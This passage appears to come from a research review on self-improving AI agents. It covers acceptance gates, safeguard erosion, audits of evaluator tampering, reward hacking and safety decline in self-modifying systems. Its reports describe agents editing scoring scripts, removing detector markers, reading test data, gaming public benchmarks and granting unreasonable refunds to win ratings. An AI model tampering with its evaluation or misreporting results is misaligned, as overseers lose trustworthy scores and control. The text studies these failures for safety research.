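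### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic gate can judge every possible edit correctly. Their model treats agents as arbitrary computer programs. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must always finish with a verdict. It should accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

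For any such gate, this construction produces a candidate that it gets wrong:

1. Choose a current program p that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the pair (p, q). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts q, make q output 0. Its score is then 0, so the gate has accepted an edit that is no improvement.
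4. If the gate rejects q, make q output 1. Its score is then 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

For the coding agent, q would be a version that fixes bugs only if the gate would reject that version. The researchers also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

Under the theorem's strong assumptions, candidates can be any program, can contain the gate and can run for any length of time. The gate must be a program that always returns a decision, and it must never accept a bad edit or reject a good one. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad edit. A gate that requires proof also never accepts a bad edit if its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

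Moser and colleagues considered several ways around the result:

- A gate that uses random numbers cannot keep its error rate below one third on every pair. If it could, an ordinary program could work through all the possible random choices and take the majority verdict, which would make it a perfect gate.
- Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. A system that sees enough verdicts might also learn to predict them.
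- A gate that remembers earlier decisions fails on some candidate in each of its possible states.
- A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem because a person isn't a computer program of the required kind. This doesn't mean that people make no mistakes.

### What time limits restore

Real gates have time limits and evaluate a finite number of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that these limits restore the guarantee in a weaker form. Their procedure runs each of B proposals for at most T steps and returns the first one that scores higher than the current program within that time. If such a proposal exists, the procedure finds one. The troublesome candidate no longer breaks the guarantee because it would have to run the whole procedure inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0.

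The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often practical gates fail. Moser and colleagues also prove a result that matters more for these gates because it applies even with time limits. Suppose version 0 can solve all 50 tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit on any of them. Each edit then makes one slow solution fast enough and breaks another slow one.

| Accepted edits | Solved within the time limit | Solved if given enough time |
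|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each edit raises the measured score, so even a perfectly accurate gate accepts all 25, although the number of tasks the agent can solve falls by half. This failure can occur without luck and without a candidate that runs the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

### How a gate can lose every safeguard

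The same thing can happen to safeguards that rarely affect the score. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested an assistant whose notes contained several people's login details. Its harness included four written safeguards against using the wrong person's login. One labelled each login with its owner, and another told the assistant to check a login against the user's own details. With the DeepSeek model they used, either was enough on its own. The other two, a check of the account after login and a general instruction to act only for the user, reduced misuse but did not prevent it reliably.

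In most of the experiments, the proposal in each round was to delete one safeguard chosen at random. The gate compared the old and new harness on 40 tasks, about four of which contained someone else's login. If another good safeguard remained, a deletion, which So and colleagues then call "masked", caused new misuse in only 1.6% of the tasks with a login, so four such tasks would reveal it about 6% of the time. Deleting the last good safeguard caused new misuse in 42% of these tasks.

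They measured the loss of redundancy using the "margin", the smallest number of further deletions that would raise the misuse rate above 5%. The original harness had a margin of 2. The table compares five gates over six runs of up to eight rounds each. Its last column gives the misuse rate when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harness.

| Gate | Accepts a deletion if | Runs that lost protection | Mean final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
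|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the new harness solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | as greedy, with no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | as greedy, with misuse at most 5% and none new in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | as greedy, and the harness stays safe after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | the gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

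Four of the greedy runs deleted all four safeguards. Most of the accepted deletions brought no lasting benefit, since the final harnesses solved 36% of ordinary tasks in a fresh test, compared with 40% for the original. The audit veto kept every harness safe with the original model, but it allowed most of the redundancy to be removed. The weaker model relied mainly on the ownership labels, so a harness without them was much less safe with it. That model solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, and the harnesses from different gates differed little with two stronger models, so the last column is closer to a stress test than a forecast.

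The paired test did best because these safeguards had little effect on the score, so deleting one rarely produced a significant gain. But it is also very conservative, and would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

It also fails when a safeguard lowers performance. In a second environment, an agent had only a few steps to delete old files. Asking the owner before deleting used up a step, so removing that safeguard raised the success rate, and the paired test correctly found the gain significant. Seven of twelve runs with DeepSeek lost the protection.

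Larger batches made the problem worse because they made the gate better at detecting the gain from deleting the safeguard. When asking the owner lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed safe under the paired test with batches of 20 tasks, and none did with batches of 40. An error budget would not prevent this either. The fault is in the fitness criterion, which leaves out safety, so deleting the safeguard really does improve the score.

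### Protecting the safeguards themselves

As one of two remedies, So and colleagues moved the safety text outside the part of the harness that the system could edit. In four runs where a language model could rewrite everything else in the harness, the final versions kept the text and misused logins in only 1.9% of tests with the weaker model. However, one final version gained a new tip that discouraged extra account checks.

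Protecting a rule doesn't stop the system from writing another that contradicts it. The prompt optimizer GEPA produced a similar conflict without any lock. It kept the login rules word for word in all three runs, but in two it added an instruction to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, those two harnesses misused logins in 2 of 40 tests and 5 of 40, compared with none of 80 for the original.

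The other remedy, the margin-aware gate in the table, kept every harness safe in the file-deletion environment, but the success rate was 35 percentage points lower than it could have been. Designers also have to know which parts of the harness are safeguards before they can protect or test them.

Researchers planted the deletions in most of these experiments, so the results don't show how often real systems lose safeguards. The Infinity Machine's gate could also miss a masked deletion, since it measures only success and cost on five programming tasks, and a shorter prompt costs less. The system's most important protections are less exposed because the kernel controls the isolated containers where agents run and keeps hidden data out of them.

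### What a fixed gate does and does not buy

A fixed gate makes it harder for the system to tamper with its score and gives every edit the same test. With fresh data and an error budget, it can also limit how often a useless edit passes by luck. But these measures also protect the mistakes in the evaluator that people wrote, so someone outside the loop has to notice and correct them.

The Infinity Machine often needed such corrections. Its developer rewrote the judge of astronomical claims four times. He also replaced the list of search strategies that the kernel offered to agents working on mathematics, after several of these agents had made little use of their time. The next session on the same problem improved on a published result. *Infinity Machine* counts these corrections as kernel changes made by a person and describes the developer's changes to the harness as the most consequential.

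The kernel also lets agents write evaluators for new problems, and locks each evaluator after a series of checks. In one case, an agent wrote an evaluator for sorting 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, but set the scoring range backwards. A network with 179 comparisons would have beaten the record of 180 but received a lower score. The kernel's tests, a second agent that audited the evaluator and an independent check of the final answer all missed the error. It did no damage because no agent found such a network.

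Some fixed limits do not depend on a score. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents can write their own tools but cannot give those tools more authority than the agents already have. This limit would still apply if the evaluator were wrong, but it cannot be used to decide which tools are worth keeping.

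## An audit of tampering in published self-improvement runs

Most evidence of tampering in self-improving systems comes from single incidents, such as the DGM agent that removed the markers its detector relied on. To find out how common tampering is, Wang and colleagues used a language model to check the changes that five published systems had made to their code. It flagged tampering in all five, in 18% to 85% of iterations depending on the system. These figures include false alarms and honest bugs, so they are a poor estimate of how often a reported score was wrong.

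### Two labels for each edit

The audit takes everything that a system changed in one iteration as a single unit, which may contain many edits. Any edit that breaks a rule gets two labels. One is its functional role, the point in the loop where it acts:

- Execution loads and runs a version.
- Evaluation turns the version's output into scores or judgments.
- Selection decides which versions to keep or build on.
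- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation passes versions, records or memory on to later iterations.

The other label is the obligation the edit breaks. Wang and colleagues define seven, shown here with invented examples for the coding agent.

| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the claim based on it | Counts opened files and reports the total as bug-fixing skill |
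| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saves a score of 1.0 instead of 0.46 |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its rules | Retries failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reads the benchmark's hidden tests |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected objects keep their contents | Deletes an official test |
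| Provenance | Each item has the right version, run and source | Credits version 1 with another version's results |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaves out tasks on which the agent ran out of steps |

An auditor assigns both labels by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the change benefited the new version. A careless bug in a logging function can therefore count as tampering even if it lowers the score. Tampering in this sense is much broader than evaluator tampering, which makes results look better than they are.

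### Planting tampering to test the auditors

Real changes have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose labels they knew. They started with recorded changes from HyperAgents, the DGM and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of language-model calls. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol then added one to five pairs of edits to each change. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation.

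For the coding agent, a pair of edits might change the code that averages the 50 results. Suppose version 1 ran out of steps on ten of the tasks it failed. The tampered edit excludes those ten from the average, which raises the score from 23/50 = 0.46 to 23/40 = 0.575. The benign edit also identifies them, but only to print how many there were. Since the same model wrote both edits, an auditor can't do well just by recognizing that model's style.

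There were two tests. In classification, the auditor saw the whole change and judged particular lines. In localization, it had to find the tampered lines itself, which is closer to a real audit. The table shows six of the auditors.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Planted tampering found | Benign controls flagged | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
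| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering by flagging nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it did fairly well at about a thirtieth of Sol's cost. Luna might have had an advantage in the test, since a model from the same family wrote the planted edits. But Claude Opus 5, from a different company, did about as well, so any advantage was probably small.

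The auditors were much worse at saying what was wrong with an edit. In the localization test, Luna found the tampering and labeled it with the correct role in 40.2% of cases, and with the correct obligation in 46.0%. Among the edits it found, it got the role right only a little more than half the time.

### What Luna reported in real runs

Two of the five systems, ADAS and ScientistOne, have not yet been described in this report. ADAS is the project that introduced Meta Agent Search. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its task workspace rather than its own harness, and Wang and colleagues included it as a boundary case.

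| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The audit covers only each system's main runs, so it probably leaves out the DGM's marker removal, which happened in a separate experiment.

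The rates don't rise with the amount of control a system has over its own loop. ADAS has the highest rate and AFlow the lowest, though both follow a fixed search procedure. HyperAgents, which can rewrite its meta agent, falls between them. This is only weak evidence against a link, because the systems also used different models and tasks and wrote different amounts of code per iteration. ADAS writes a complete new agent each time, which gives an auditor more to flag.

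The systems also differ in which parts of the loop their findings concern. Evaluation accounted for 59% of findings in HyperAgents and 38% in AFlow, execution for 42% in ADAS and 41% in ScientistOne, and recording for 30% in the DGM. Half of the HyperAgents findings were breaches of procedural integrity, as were 41% of those in ADAS. The most common problem in AFlow was provenance, at 48%. The DGM's findings were more mixed, with 27% concerning representational fidelity and 22% completeness. These profiles are rough because Luna often got the role wrong, and the AFlow and ScientistOne profiles are also based on only about 20 findings each.

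### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna flagged 6.3% of the benign controls. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten benign edits would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

A system that made ten benign edits per iteration and never tampered would therefore show a tampering rate of about 48%. False alarms alone would produce the published rates if each iteration contained about 29 benign edits in ADAS, 20 in HyperAgents, 15 in the DGM, 5 in ScientistOne and 3 in AFlow. A change that spans several files could easily contain that many.

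The false-alarm rate in real runs could be higher or lower than 6.3%. It could be lower because Wang and colleagues designed the benign controls to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits should be easier to clear. But it could also be higher, because the test counted only flags on lines inside a planted benign edit and ignored flags on the system's own edits around them, which are what Luna had to judge in the real audit.

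The share of findings that are real also depends on how common tampering is. If 20 of every 1,000 edits were tampered with, Luna would catch 15 and wrongly flag about 62 of the 980 benign edits, so only one finding in five would be real. If 100 were tampered with, it would catch 75 and wrongly flag 57, so slightly more than half of its findings would be real.

Random errors don't fully explain the results, however. If the 145 findings in ADAS had been scattered at random over its roughly 130 iterations, about 33% of the iterations would have had none, but only 15% did. Perhaps nearly every new agent contained one questionable edit, or perhaps Luna tends to report something even when a change is clean. Testing Luna on changes that people had already checked and found clean would help to tell these explanations apart.

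Some of the findings are probably real. The prompt for writing the planted edits included examples of tampering that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in real runs. They also inspected a sample of Luna's findings. But the published rates are Luna's raw counts, uncorrected for false alarms or missed cases.

### Findings carried by the best agents

Tampering matters more if later versions inherit it. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of each run's final best agent and counted the findings of tampering that remained in it. These agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in the DGM, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Some findings in HyperAgents and the DGM appeared within the first ten iterations and were still there after 80 to 100. Several of AFlow's final agents had none.

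The winning agents could have accumulated their findings at the average rate, so the findings aren't evidence that tampering helped them win. HyperAgents averaged 0.94 findings per iteration, so a version with five or six modifications in its ancestry would be expected to have about five. In the DGM, three modifications would be enough to reach 3.5 findings. If the winners had longer ancestries than this, they had fewer findings per modification than average, or later edits had removed some.

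Early entry isn't surprising either, because every ancestry starts at the first agent and usually includes some early modifications, which remain unless a later version undoes them. A more informative test would compare the winners' ancestors with the rest of the archive. If tampering gave versions an advantage, findings should be more common among the ancestors.

### What the HyperAgents evaluation findings refer to

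The 59% figure for HyperAgents amounts to about 250 findings about evaluation, although the system was not supposed to edit its evaluator. According to the code documentation hosted by Mintlify, the official evaluation code is in a folder called "domains". After the meta agent finishes, the program restores this folder to its previous state and only then saves the list of changes. If Luna read these saved lists, as the audit's method implies, none of the findings can be edits to the official evaluator.

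Many of them probably concern code that the meta agents wrote to analyse their own results. Zhang and colleagues print one such function, which calculates a success rate from only the last ten result files it finds. An auditor could label this an evaluation edit that breaks completeness. The function might mislead the next meta agent, but it doesn't change any official score.

Others may concern the task agents, because two of the tasks, paper review and mathematics grading, consist of judging work, and the audit counts any code that produces "measurements, scores, or judgments" as evaluation. One evolved grader, for example, had instructions to expect full marks for about 35% of solutions. A bad quota would make the grader less accurate and lower its score, but out of context the instruction looks like tampering with an evaluator. Both explanations are inferences from the code, since the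 audit breaks down its figures only by role and obligation.

There is no evidence that any of these findings changed a reported score, and the final scores came from test tasks that the agents could not access. But restoring one folder doesn't give complete protection. The evolution-loop page, also on Mintlify, shows that the evaluator runs the agent's code in the same container from which the program later copies the results, so that code could in principle alter a result during the test. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can still game the training score even when the test tasks are withheld.

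The audit can't settle this because Luna only read code. Someone would have to rerun the best agents with scoring in a separate container and compare the results with the published ones.

If a meta agent edited the official evaluator, the clean-up step would undo the edit before the program saved the changes, so the edit would not appear among Luna's findings. It should still appear in the released logs of the meta agents' tool calls, and searching those logs for writes to the "domains" folder would be an easy way to count attempts.

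### Agents with write access to their scoring code

Atinafu and Cohen tested what agents do when they can edit the scoring script. Their benchmark has three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each episode, the agent proposes edits to a fresh workspace that contains the training script, the scoring script and the data. It could cheat by altering the scoring script or by having the training script read the test data.

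The audit compared four versions of the workspace. One had no protection, one took the score from a clean copy of the scoring code, one blocked access to the test data during training, and one did both. A scripted attacker tried to tamper with the scoring code and to access the test data during training in every episode. Ordinary agents were asked only to improve the metric.

| Protection | Scripted attacker alters score | Scripted attacker uses test data | Ordinary agents alter score |
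|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data. Scoring with a clean copy increased their median running time by about 25–31%. For a control agent that made no edits, full protection added about 2%, and the detectors raised no false alarms.

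Atinafu and Cohen found tampering attempts in 50% of episodes with each of the two language models they used, after pooling equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs. The simplest explanation is that one design edited the scoring script every time and the other never did. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how often agents in general tamper, and a third design could have changed it to 33% or 67%. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose, although the reported scores were often higher than the true ones. The language models had only about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current systems.

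The design guarantees the zeros for runs scored with a clean copy of the evaluator, so they aren't evidence that agents try to tamper less when the evaluator is locked.

A locked evaluator also does not prevent metric gaming, as the Infinity Machine's developer found with his scorers. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured this on a larger scale, with three leading models and thousands of runs. Agents repeatedly revised a program while seeing only a public set of tasks, and the researchers checked the results on a hidden set. The public score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study classifies all of these cases as reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

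Asking the agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem by 17–19 percentage points in some of the graphics-processor experiments. It did not consistently help with algorithms and sometimes made the problem worse.

### Safety can decline without tampering

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed themselves by retraining their models, storing memories, making tools or rewriting their workflows. The agents had no reason to become less safe, but they weren't trying to improve safety either.

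In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, but its language model did not change. In another, AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for short programming problems. Shao and colleagues gave both agents requests for malicious code before and after the changes, and tried adding a safety reminder afterwards.

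| Agent and measure | Before | After | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's final workflow generated three answers and combined them in a step that tended to prefer the most detailed one. This is sensible for an ordinary programming problem, but the most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most dangerous. AFlow had the lowest rate of findings in the tampering audit, and an auditor would have no reason to flag this change because it doesn't interfere with any score. As with the deleted safeguards in *Masked Erosion*, the fault is in a fitness criterion that leaves out safety.

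The SE-Agent result is harder to interpret because it compares a prompt containing the stored strategies with one that lacks them. Some of the drop in refusals may come from adding a lot of coding advice to the prompt, whoever wrote it. Reminding the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules reversed only part of the drop.

An agent can also learn from its memory to game the people it serves. In a simulation of customer service, the rate of unsafe behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then rose sharply. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. In a separate test with 40 histories written by Shao and colleagues, several leading models acted against the interests of users or their employer in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories. Because the histories were invented,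 the test shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

Retraining produced a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on tasks that the models generated themselves, checked their safety every 10 steps, and found that it fell in both. For an earlier model trained in this way, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

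The tool experiments are less informative about decline because they have no comparable measurement from before the agents changed. Agents that made a tool for a harmless task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents considered adopting outside code with hidden malicious parts, even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. A direct instruction to check for danger raised this rate to 69.0%, so much of the problem seems to be that the agents did not check unless told to.

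### The missing comparison

None of this research shows whether a self-improving system tampers more when it can edit its evaluator, all else being equal. The audit compares systems that differ in many other ways. Atinafu and Cohen kept the agents and tasks the same, but every episode started afresh, so a successful edit could not spread to later versions. It can spread in a self-improvement loop, so rates from single episodes may not apply to such loops.

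The AEvo experiment came closer to isolating the effect of protecting the evaluator, but it removed that protection and the organized record of past attempts together, and its three runs are too few to estimate a rate of tampering. No published study seems to vary only the evaluator's protection.

HyperAgents would be a convenient system for such a study, since its protection depends largely on one step that restores a folder. Half of the runs could keep this step and half could skip it, with the same starting agent, model and budget. In both groups, the program would save the changes before any restore, so that blocked attempts also counted. A clean evaluator in a separate container would score every version and hide the results from the system. The gap between reported and clean scores would measure tampering, and the clean scores of the final agents would show whether access to the evaluator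 had produced real improvement.

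## Whether control of the selection rule amounts to autonomy

An experiment of this kind could show whether access to the evaluator brings real improvement or only more tampering, but not whether the system had become more autonomous. This is because researchers use "autonomous" in several senses, and arguments about self-editing systems tend to switch between them.

### Three senses of autonomy

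A system is autonomous in one sense if it acts without human approval at each step, and in another if it chooses its own means of search, such as which versions to build on. The most demanding sense also requires it to set its own aim. The hypothetical coding agent could have any one of these kinds of autonomy largely without the others.

| Arrangement | Acts without approval | Chooses the means | Sets the aim |
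|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs 200 rounds over a weekend inside a loop that people wrote | yes | only the edits | no |
| The agent writes its own parent-selection rule, but an engineer approves every edit | no | yes | no |
| An engineer approves every edit, but the agent decides what counts as success | no | only the edits | yes |

A system that controls its selection rule has autonomy over means. This control doesn't change whether the system needs human approval, because an agent can run unattended for just as long under a rule that people wrote. Its aim also stays the same, as long as the new rule still favours versions with higher scores.

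Surveys of the field draw similar distinctions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks autonomy by whether a person takes part in the loop, reviews an automatic signal or is absent, so its ranking measures only the need for approval. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a highly autonomous workflow may add little to later progress, for example because its results fail evaluation. Even a process that involves many people can pass on most of its gains.

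*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 roadmap by Liu and colleagues, classifies systems on two independent axes. The first is what improves, which may be a single output, the language model, the harness, the environment or the Improver itself. The second is the source of feedback that drives the improvement, which may be people, results from the environment, AI judges, or evaluators that change over time. Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) share a category on the first axis because both revise their Improver. They differ on the second because task results drive Hyperagents and changing evaluators drive the RQGM. Neither axis quite captures who sets the aim. For example, benchmark results count as feedback from the environment, even though people chose the benchmark and decided what it rewards.

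### The argument that a fixed part caps progress

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a system's fixed parts limit how far it can improve. A fully self-referential system should therefore, in principle, be able to modify every part of itself, including parent selection and evaluation. If the improvement mechanism also improves, progress could accelerate. Kirsch and Schmidhuber have the related aim of reducing reliance on human engineering as far as possible.

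A fixed part limits a system's improvement only if it is the bottleneck. Improvement in Hyperagents levels off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. The language model was also fixed, and nobody has tested which of these caused the plateau.

Some fixed parts of these systems improve performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, whose rules the hyperagents could not edit, the median score was 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on robotics, no better than when they froze the meta agent. Five runs are too few to rank the two ablations, but the human-written archive seems to matter about as much as the editable meta agent.

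There is also little evidence yet that progress speeds itself up. On mathematics grading, hyperagents that had already evolved on other tasks reached 0.640 after 200 more rounds, and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

Liu and colleagues say a better test is to compare the revised Improver with the original, using the same starting system and budget. They describe two such comparisons. MetaRSI-v1, which revises its policies for updating its data, harness and model, gained 7.2 points in the second round of improvement with the revised Improver and 4.9 with the original. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gains shrank over time in both cases, and the budgets don't include the work of revising the Improver. In AIDE², an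 outer program rewrites a research agent. Three runs that used a research agent found this way as the outer program ended almost level with three that used the original, at about 0.780 and 0.782. Both comparisons test an Improver as a whole, so they don't show what control of selection adds.

### What self-editing cannot add

Zhang and colleagues also write that hyperagents can potentially improve themselves at any computable task. Lu proved a result about how much the editing itself can contribute to this. It concerns tasks that ask a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether the number is prime. Let A stand for all the outside sources of answers that a system can consult, such as a database or a teacher. Lu defines the class

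C(A) = { D : some program with access to A always answers task D correctly }

with no limit on time or memory. If a self-improving system as a whole always finishes with the right answer to task D, then D belongs to C(A), however often the system has rewritten its solver, evaluator or improver.

The proof treats the system's code as data. A single fixed program can store the current code, run it one step at a time and record any changes. When the system rewrites its evaluator, the fixed program reads different data at the next step. It therefore reaches the same answers as the self-editing system without changing itself. A new source of answers, by contrast, can make more tasks solvable even if the agent's code stays the same.

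This theorem holds sources of information fixed, not computing power, and sets no limit on speed. Suppose an agent has a slow method for testing whether numbers are prime, and it stores one more answer at each stage. After a million stages, it can look up the first million answers immediately. The agent is now much more useful, although with enough time it could have answered all the same questions at the start. Lu explicitly leaves open how fast practical capability can grow.

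Like the impossibility theorem for acceptance gates, this result allows programs unlimited time, so it is a weak objection to self-editing in practice. People mostly want a better coding agent to do possible tasks faster or more reliably.

One of Lu's experiments bears more directly on the value of an editable search rule. A learner had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions, in an order set by a small program. Halfway through the experiment, the most common inputs changed. After that, a fixed program let the learner guarantee the right answer for an average of 9% of inputs before it had asked all its questions, compared with 50% for a program that kept revising itself. But a simple hand-written rule that worked out a new order from recent inputs reached 53% and used about one sixty-fifth as many samples. The editable selection rule in Hyperagents also performed better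 than a simple baseline but worse than a hand-written rule.

### The argument that human choice only moves up a level

Zhang and colleagues concede that every working system has a fixed boundary somewhere. If so, letting a system rewrite its selection rule does not seem to remove human choice, because the system still follows other rules that people wrote. In the Hyperagents selection experiment, people decided that the newest agent would choose the parents. In EvoX, people wrote the formula that scores search strategies and decided how little progress would trigger a replacement.

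Kirsch and Schmidhuber went further than most in trying to remove the upper level. Their method, which they call fitness monotonic execution, starts with one neural network with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a stored version of the network, favouring versions with a higher average reward.
2. That version runs in its environment for 1,000 steps.
3. At each step, the network produces an action and also changes its own weights.
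4. The program stores the changed network as a new version.

The network must be able to change all of its weights, because any weight it could not change would keep an arbitrary value. But the program still selects strongly among versions. It sorts them into 100 bands by performance and picks from better bands exponentially more often. On the most natural reading of the published settings, the top ten bands get about 86% of the runs when every band contains some versions. People also chose the network's architecture.

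All of the experiments used selection, and the baseline that made random changes used the same kind. That baseline lost on pole balancing but did equally well on the slot-machine task, where selection was evidently enough. In a third task, the better slot-machine arm switched at random times. Only networks that received the reward as an input adapted to the switches, so selection between versions could not replace feedback within a run.

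One reply to the argument is that if every system has fixed parts, they can't distinguish autonomous systems from the rest. People, for example, don't choose their own biology. But systems differ in how much their fixed rules leave open. The rule "run the better versions more often" leaves open far more than a complete formula for choosing parents and writing edits.

Lu offers another reply, which distinguishes needing people once from needing them all the time. Suppose a person privately decides which of two goals a system should pursue, and no other source reveals the choice. The system can't discover the choice by editing itself, so the person has to communicate it. But one message is enough, and the system can then run without further help. The argument about fixed boundaries is therefore much stronger against the claim that a system sets its own aim than against the claim that it works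 unattended or chooses how to search.

### A search with no selection

If selection is essential, a search without it should do badly. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested such a search. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes the next editor whether or not it is better. The first agent was a modified version of the DGM's starting agent. No benchmark task or score influenced the search.

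Each agent instead read records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and code changes. Two lines of agents ran side by side for ten generations and shared their records. The "capability" line had instructions to build tools for things it could not yet do, and the "adaptive" line to get better at changing its approach when something failed. Yang and colleagues ran the search once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models, using a stronger model for the edits and a cheaper one for the benchmark tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

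| Benchmark and models | Starting agent | Capability agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

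The two final agents did better on average than the starting agent in all six rows. However, the results come from only two searches, and most of the differences are small. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, each DeepSeek agent solved 104 of 120 tasks, compared with 98 for the starting agent.

Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that used benchmark scores. One always edited the latest version, and the other chose parents from an archive. Both picked their final agent by its score on ten development tasks. With DeepSeek, these agents solved 81.8% and 86.4% of the other 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the agents from the score-based searches solved 73.3% and 70.0%, about the same as SelfSearch. SelfSearch cost $4.03, roughly half as much as either score-based search. The GPT results were similarly close.

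This is weaker evidence against selection than it seems. A score from ten tasks has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so choosing between similar versions by that score is little better than choosing at random. The experiment suggests that a poor selection signal may not be worth obtaining, but it doesn't show how SelfSearch would compare with a search that tested each version on hundreds of tasks.

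Selection probably also matters less when most of the proposed edits are sound. In their first two generations, the GPT agents added tools for replacing exact text and viewing selected lines. The DGM had found much the same improvements at far greater cost, but it used older models, and many of its edits left agents unable to edit code. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks started from random weights and depended much more on selection.

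Yang and colleagues found some sign that the agents also became better editors. With DeepSeek, the average on SWE-bench Verified was 83.8% instead of 86.7% both when the original agent made every edit and when agents could not read the earlier records. With GPT, each of these changes lowered the average by about two points. Each difference amounts to only two to four tasks.

People wrote the goal and the two sets of instructions, and they refined the goal's wording over pilot runs by reading what the agents did. A program outside the editable code fixed the model and the spending limits. Within those limits, the agents decided what to change, ran their own checks and worked without approval. They had a good deal of autonomy in how they pursued the goal, even though they had no selection rule to control and almost no say in what the goal was.

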